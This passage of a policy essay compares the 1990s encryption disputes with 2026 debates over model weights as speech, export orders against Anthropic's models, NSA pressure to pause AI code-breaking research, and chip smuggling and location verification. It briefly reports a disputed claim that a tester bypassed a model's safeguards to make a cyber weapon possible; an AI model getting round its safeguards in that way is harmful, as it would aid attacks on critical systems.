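Rozenshtein also borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*, which protected source code as a way to exchange ideas. Kerr argued that everything expresses information about itself. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but this does not make padlocks speech.

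One good point for the opposing view is that scientists do study weights. They need the actual numbers, which they measure and alter to find out how a model works, even though they cannot read them directly. Rozenshtein grants that raw scientific data may deserve protection even if it is unreadable, but answers that people mostly use weights to run models. Judge Nelson made the same objection about encryption code in his *Bernstein* dissent, and it is stronger for weights, because probably only a tiny share of the people who download them study them.

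The other point concerns the people who use models. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects what a model writes, partly because people have a right to receive information and to use tools to speak. A ban on weights might then burden speech even if the weights themselves are not speech. Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use models, much as the government could not ban the sale of a video game, but he replied in 2024 that most of them use models hosted by a company and so do not need the weights. That was a fair answer to a ban on publishing weights, but it does not justify an order cutting off the hosted model, like the one the government issued two years later.

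In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, moved the law towards Rozenshtein's position. It upheld the dismissal of a challenge by the company Defense Distributed to a New Jersey law against distributing files that let a 3D printer make a gun. The court held that the First Amendment does not protect code simply because it is code, and that judges must consider what the particular code does and how people use it. A developer claiming First Amendment protection for publishing weights would therefore have to show that the weights communicate something.

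A developer who convinced a court that model weights are speech could still lose the case. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. The speech argument therefore protects research papers and training code much better than it protects weights.

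### Attack and defence

The crypto wars left good evidence that limits on encryption hurt the people who rely on it. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, Daniel Castro (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, extends the point to AI. He cites Blaze's attack on the Clipper chip and the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the random numbers that software uses to make keys. The NSA secretly influenced the federal standard for it, and NIST withdrew the method after Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks. Castro concludes that if the government stops researchers from looking for weaknesses, consumers, companies and the government will be more exposed.

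The usual reply is that encryption mainly protects people, whereas a capable model can also be used to attack them. A criminal can use a cipher to hide messages but not to break into a hospital's computers. A model that finds flaws in software can use the same skill to help the hospital's engineers repair them or to help an intruder exploit them. Developers accept this in practice. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies were strengthening their models' safeguards to prevent the models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

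Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on how fast defenders can fix flaws. A company can often fix an ordinary software bug within days, but if the flaw is in the mathematics of a cipher, everyone who uses the cipher has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying to replace the vulnerable encryption in their own systems and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. Until then, anyone who discovered the same weaknesses would have an advantage over them, and no upgrade can protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

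So Castro's argument is a good reason to let defenders use the best models and to worry about rules that lock some of them out, but it does little to justify giving everyone the same models at once.

### Two export controls on models

The US government first put model weights under export control in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. Companies needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model to most of the world if its training had taken more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that few if any models had then reached. Published weights were exempt. Closed models less capable than the best open-weight model were also exempt, so more closed models would become exempt as open models improved.

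President Clinton's 1996 rules for encryption made no such allowance for published software or rival products. Nobody found out how well the new approach worked, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, that it was rescinding the rule.

The next attempt was much blunter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a letter that Anthropic received from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026. By the company's account, the department ordered it to suspend access to its two newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. American customers lost the product entirely, whereas the 1990s controls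 had left many Americans with a weaker version of Netscape's browser.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that made a cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find.

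Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks that it probably used an "is informed" letter, with which it can impose a licence requirement on a company at once, without first asking the public for comments. He considers three things that the department might have been trying to control:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, but customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would mostly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, through the deemed-export rule, including researchers whom the company might need to fix the very problem that worried the government.
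- **Dangerous answers.** The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. If a model gives a foreigner that information, the answer itself may be an export.
- **Any use of the model.** When a customer in Paris sends a question to a server in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia. The government has not traditionally treated foreign use of software on American servers as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under the controls, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law was enough.

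An order as broad as the one Anthropic described needs either the last of these or an argument that the company's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous answers from foreigners. If a court held that using a model is protected speech, such a letter would also be open to challenge because it had none of the procedural safeguards that Judge Fletcher had required in *Bernstein*, such as prompt review by a judge.

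The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), but this did not settle the legal question.

The episode is weak evidence against the futility argument, which concerns copies beyond the government's reach. Supporters of controls might cite it as proof that controls on AI can work, since one letter shut down two leading models in an evening, but the only copies were on servers used by a single American company, which obeyed. The ban also lasted just 19 days, too short to show whether foreign users would have found an equivalent. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, they already had an equivalent in that American model.

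### The NSA and AI code-breaking

The closest repetition of the crypto wars began in private in the summer of 2026 and again involves the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause the work, partly because they feared that China would steal it.

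Part of this became public in December. On 2 December the NSA urged the owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect post-quantum methods and were not an immediate threat. They kept the details secret and did not mention a pause.

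Reuters reported on 6 December, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was considering three further measures: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look at any significant code-breaking result, and limits on customers' use of commercial models to find weaknesses in ciphers. The Jerusalem Post also ran the article, under the title *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. VandeHei is less sure that all of them complied.

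Reuters compared the plan to the failed encryption controls of the 1990s, and Castro compared it to Clipper. Neither is a very close match, because Clipper and the export rules limited the encryption people could use to protect themselves, whereas the NSA now wants to limit research on breaking encryption. The better comparison is the voluntary review of cryptography papers that began in 1981, when the agency was also worried about what outsiders might discover.

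The 1981 scheme was much milder because it was voluntary, covered only finished papers and allowed an appeal. The pauses of 2026 stop the research itself, and a clearance rule would determine who may do it. No comparable right of appeal is publicly known, and Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. It is also harder to refuse a request from a government that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June. VandeHei says the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

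The NSA has a stronger case than it had in 1981. Bobby Inman's reviewers worried about a "blockbuster" paper that never came, but this time the AI companies themselves say they have found real weaknesses. The agency also has only a few companies to deal with, at least inside the United States.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supports a leading role for the government. On a podcast released on 6 December, he called cryptography a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide "who sees what, when". But he also expects many models around the world to become very good at mathematics and to find serious flaws in current ciphers (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*). If he is right, a pause can only delay the discovery of these flaws.

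Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that by 7 December, industry figures and independent experts were arguing that controls on research would harm national security. Experts told Reuters that a clearance rule would probably shut the companies' foreign researchers out, even from work they had written themselves, and would give rivals abroad an advantage. Soghoian also distrusts the NSA's motives, because an agency that both protects and breaks codes could use a first look at the research for either purpose. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), he complains that the government has not named the affected ciphers and that the experts who know are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. He fears that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and break important systems. Secrecy caused Inman the same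 difficulty in 1979, when he asked academics to accept a danger that he could not show them.

The critics object to some items on the NSA's list more than others. Two days before the Reuters report, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She welcomes closer coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous results, but opposes slowing the research because adversaries may make the same discoveries anyway. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval in their joint statement. The two companies had already reported their findings to the government and begun to restrict what customers could do. The dispute is therefore over the clearances and the pause.

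The case for the pause depends on timing. If Chinese labs were about 90 days behind in this kind of mathematics when Anthropic stopped in October, they could reach the same results by January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI may not have finished replacing their own vulnerable encryption by then, and most other organisations will probably take longer. A pause might still keep the results from being stolen in the meantime, but it would also stop the American researchers best placed to find out what else needs replacing.

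## The precedent in arguments over AI chips

Chips are easier to control than the models that run on them. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those chips. Critics cite the crypto wars to argue that export controls on chips will fail, as the controls on encryption did, and that requiring security features in the chips would repeat the mistakes of the Clipper chip. These arguments often appear together, but neither depends on the other. Someone could think the export controls work well and still oppose building anything into the chips to enforce them.

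### Will chip controls fail too?

One leaked copy of PGP could be duplicated for users around the world, but a smuggler has to obtain every chip individually. Chips are also much harder to make than encryption software, which programmers in 35 foreign countries were writing by 1999. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and the US government has influence over both companies.

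Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued early on, in *Whack-a-Chip*, that the controls were futile. They studied Tencent, a Chinese technology company that released the large model Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. Tencent had trained it on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within the export rules. The H20's peak speed is only about 15% of that of the H100, then Nvidia's leading chip, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes, against the usual 80). More memory lets engineers split a large model across fewer chips, which reduces the traffic between chips that slows training. Tencent also saved computation with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software could overcome limits on hardware.

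They also found mentions of restricted chips in Tencent's own publications. One paper described work on eight H100s, which is good evidence of a leak but not of a large one. The software argument is also incomplete. Efficient software may let China reach a given level of ability despite the controls, but it does not close the gap with American companies, which can use the same techniques on better chips.

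Evidence on the size of the leak is better now, though still poor. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. The 140,000 figure is the middle of a range, from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in 2025.

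Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded in a House interview in December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, as Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. Much of the questioning that week concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after the United States barred sales to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. It had no customers and ended that year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, borrowed heavily and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. It did this without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in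 June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Huang told the Senate that he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and he would not give senators a number.

Chinese companies could also rent chips that stayed outside China. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, cited reports in his opening statement at the Senate hearing of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

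The Commerce Department tried to stop this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so a Chinese company can still rent up to roughly 760 of them. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

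China's own chip production is the closest parallel to the foreign encryption products of the 1990s. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His department had a reason to give a low number. But if his figure and the smuggling estimate are both about right, smugglers brought China more than two-thirds as many chips in 2024 as Huawei could make in 2025, and the smuggled chips were generally better. Output has probably grown since. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China* reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to train and run on Huawei's chips, and that Alibaba says its own chips are in mass production.

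The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify and China about 15%, though these clusters were only a fraction of the world's total. A five-to-one lead is hard to reconcile with the claim that the controls do nothing. The sceptics' best evidence is that China's best models are still only months behind, but nobody knows how far behind they would be if Chinese companies had been free to buy whatever chips they wanted.

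The American government has not wanted the controls to be as tight as possible either. In January 2026 it began licensing sales to China of the H200, a successor to the H100. The Institute for Progress, in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), estimated that the new policy could allow sales of up to a million chips, about seven times the number estimated to have been smuggled in 2024. Few arrived. H200 sales in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), and Blockport reports that China itself was blocking shipments. Beijing apparently preferred to protect the market for Chinese chips, even if Chinese developers had less computing power for a while.

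### The controls on fast computers

The 1990s export rules for fast computers are a closer precedent for the chip controls than the encryption rules. Officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence above a certain limit. In 1996, for a group of countries that included China and Russia, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. Ordinary computers kept getting fast enough to reach the limits, and in 1999 Apple ran advertisements boasting that the government classed its new desktop computer as a weapon. Presidents Clinton and Bush repeatedly raised the limits, and by early 2002 a single limit of 190,000 MTOPS applied to both kinds of buyer. Buyers could also link many uncontrolled machines into one powerful cluster, much as Tencent did with its H20s.

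The chip limits have started to move in the same way. The H200 scores more than three times the department's original limit of 4,800 units. In a statement from his part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), Kessler justified the change by saying that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". An official could have given the same reason for raising the limits on desktop computers in 1999. In the 1990s, though, the government had to raise the limits or else license the sale of ordinary office equipment. In January 2026 it had a choice, because no foreign company was selling an equivalent of the H200 in large numbers.

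The purpose of a control also affects how long it stays useful. Officials in the 1990s worried about particular tasks, such as designing nuclear weapons, that need a roughly fixed amount of computing. Once any office could buy that much, the control no longer worked. If the aim is to keep American AI ahead of Chinese AI, a limit that rises every year can still be effective, provided it rises no faster than the best chips improve. If the aim is to keep China from gaining a specific dangerous ability, such as finding flaws in ciphers, the 1990s precedent is more discouraging, because better software steadily reduces the computing that any given ability requires.

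### Is a chip that reports its location another Clipper?

Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat smuggling. It would require exporters to use location verification, a way to check which country an exported chip is in. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia that summer over claims that its chips could be tracked and remotely disabled, and referred to the American proposals in their statement. Fortune (2025) noted that such concerns in Beijing could endanger Nvidia's H20 sales.

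Days later, in August 2025, Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a built-in means of disabling chips would be a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and it cited the Clipper chip as an example of how such schemes go wrong. Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese customers, and it gets paid for a chip wherever the chip ends up, but neither fact makes its argument wrong.

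Nvidia wrote that flaws in the Clipper chip could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, but Matt Blaze's attack only helped users escape government access. Nvidia's claims that Clipper created a central weakness and put customers off are better supported.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that the Chip Security Act requires only a way to determine a chip's location. It quotes a clause stating that the bill must not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group calls this a ban on kill switches, which overstates a clause that only keeps the bill from requiring them. A company could still install one, or a later law could require it. But the clause does answer the charge that this bill would force Nvidia to build one.

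The method the Action Fund favours works by timing a reply:

1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends the result back. The signature proves which chip replied.
3. The server measures the time that has passed. No signal travels faster than light, so the time puts an upper limit on the distance.

Suppose that a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply 10 milliseconds later. The signal had at most five milliseconds each way. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip would be within 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not in China.

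A slow reply proves much less, because congestion or an indirect cable route can delay the reply from a chip that has never moved. The Action Fund says the method can place a chip to within about 50 miles. At fibre speed, that precision requires a reply within about 0.8 milliseconds, so the server must be close to the chip. Showing only that the chip is outside China is easier.

The differences from key escrow are large:

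| | Clipper | Ping-based location check |
|---|---|---|
| What is the secret? | A copy of every chip's unit key, in two shares | Each chip's signing key, with no copy elsewhere |
| Who holds it? | Two government agencies | The chip |
| What does a thief gain? | With both shares, the means to decrypt calls | The means to impersonate that chip and fake its location |
| What does the check expose? | The content of conversations | The chip's identity and rough location |

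The server needs only the public half of the signing key, so it holds no secrets for a spy to steal. The check shares a weakness with Clipper because both depend on a device in the hands of someone who may want to defeat it. A smuggler gains nothing by relaying the server's messages to China, since the detour adds time. But a smuggler who extracted the signing key could put it on a computer in Singapore and answer from there. The check also can't stop a Chinese company from renting a chip in Malaysia and using it over the internet, because the chip is where it should be.

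A record of where the chips are would itself be sensitive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recommends geolocation for chips and also describes how states might sabotage a rival's data centres. A foreign government that read the paper might worry that Washington could use the location records to sabotage its data centres.

The Clipper comparison is strongest here. Foreign customers rejected Clipper because they distrusted the people behind it, and a sound mechanism would not have changed their minds. Industry groups made a similar point to congressional leaders in a September 2026 letter quoted by Roll Call. They argued that the bill would do harm even if it only made Washington appear to have more control over American products. The Action Fund counters that without verification the government has to restrict whole countries to stop smuggling. The November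 rule restricted five countries in this way, and their data-centre companies might well prefer verification by ping to those restrictions.

Some proposals would come much closer to Clipper. In 2025 Foster told Reuters that he also wanted to stop chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review, reports that he plans a bill in the new year to require licences to operate advanced chips. Somebody would have to hold the key that signs those licences. A thief who stole it could license smuggled chips, and an attacker who disrupted the licensing system might shut down legitimate ones in hospitals and banks. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure would then be right, although the contents of users'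 work would stay private, unlike calls on a Clipper phone.

### Feasibility and the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in the same interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

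Nvidia has since largely confirmed his account. In December 2025 it had announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in, partly from the delay in its communications. On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang faced the House, Nvidia made the tool compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its chips. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, which refutes the claim that tracking is infeasible. It is still fair to call tracking "untested", because the tool has not yet been used on many owners with a strong reason to cheat.

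The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill 42–0 in March 2026. Senate Republicans later agreed to add Tom Cotton's similar bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. Negotiations continued in November, and on 3 December Tim Scott signalled support for chip bills that members of his committee want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

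The House committee's text is milder than either side's rhetoric suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique that quotes its main provisions, is by a supporter of tougher rules who disclaims any legal expertise. The Commerce Department would have a year, up from 180 days in the original bill, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. It could choose pings or "periodic on-site audits", though Rehman objects that a smuggler with notice of an audit could move the evidence. Exporters would have to report chips whose location they could not confirm. The department could also keep a register of where every exported chip is and who uses it, which is hard to reconcile with the Action Fund's assurance that location data would stay with companies unless something went wrong. The department could require stronger mechanisms only after a study, due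 two years after the act passes, and could then take up to two more years to do so.
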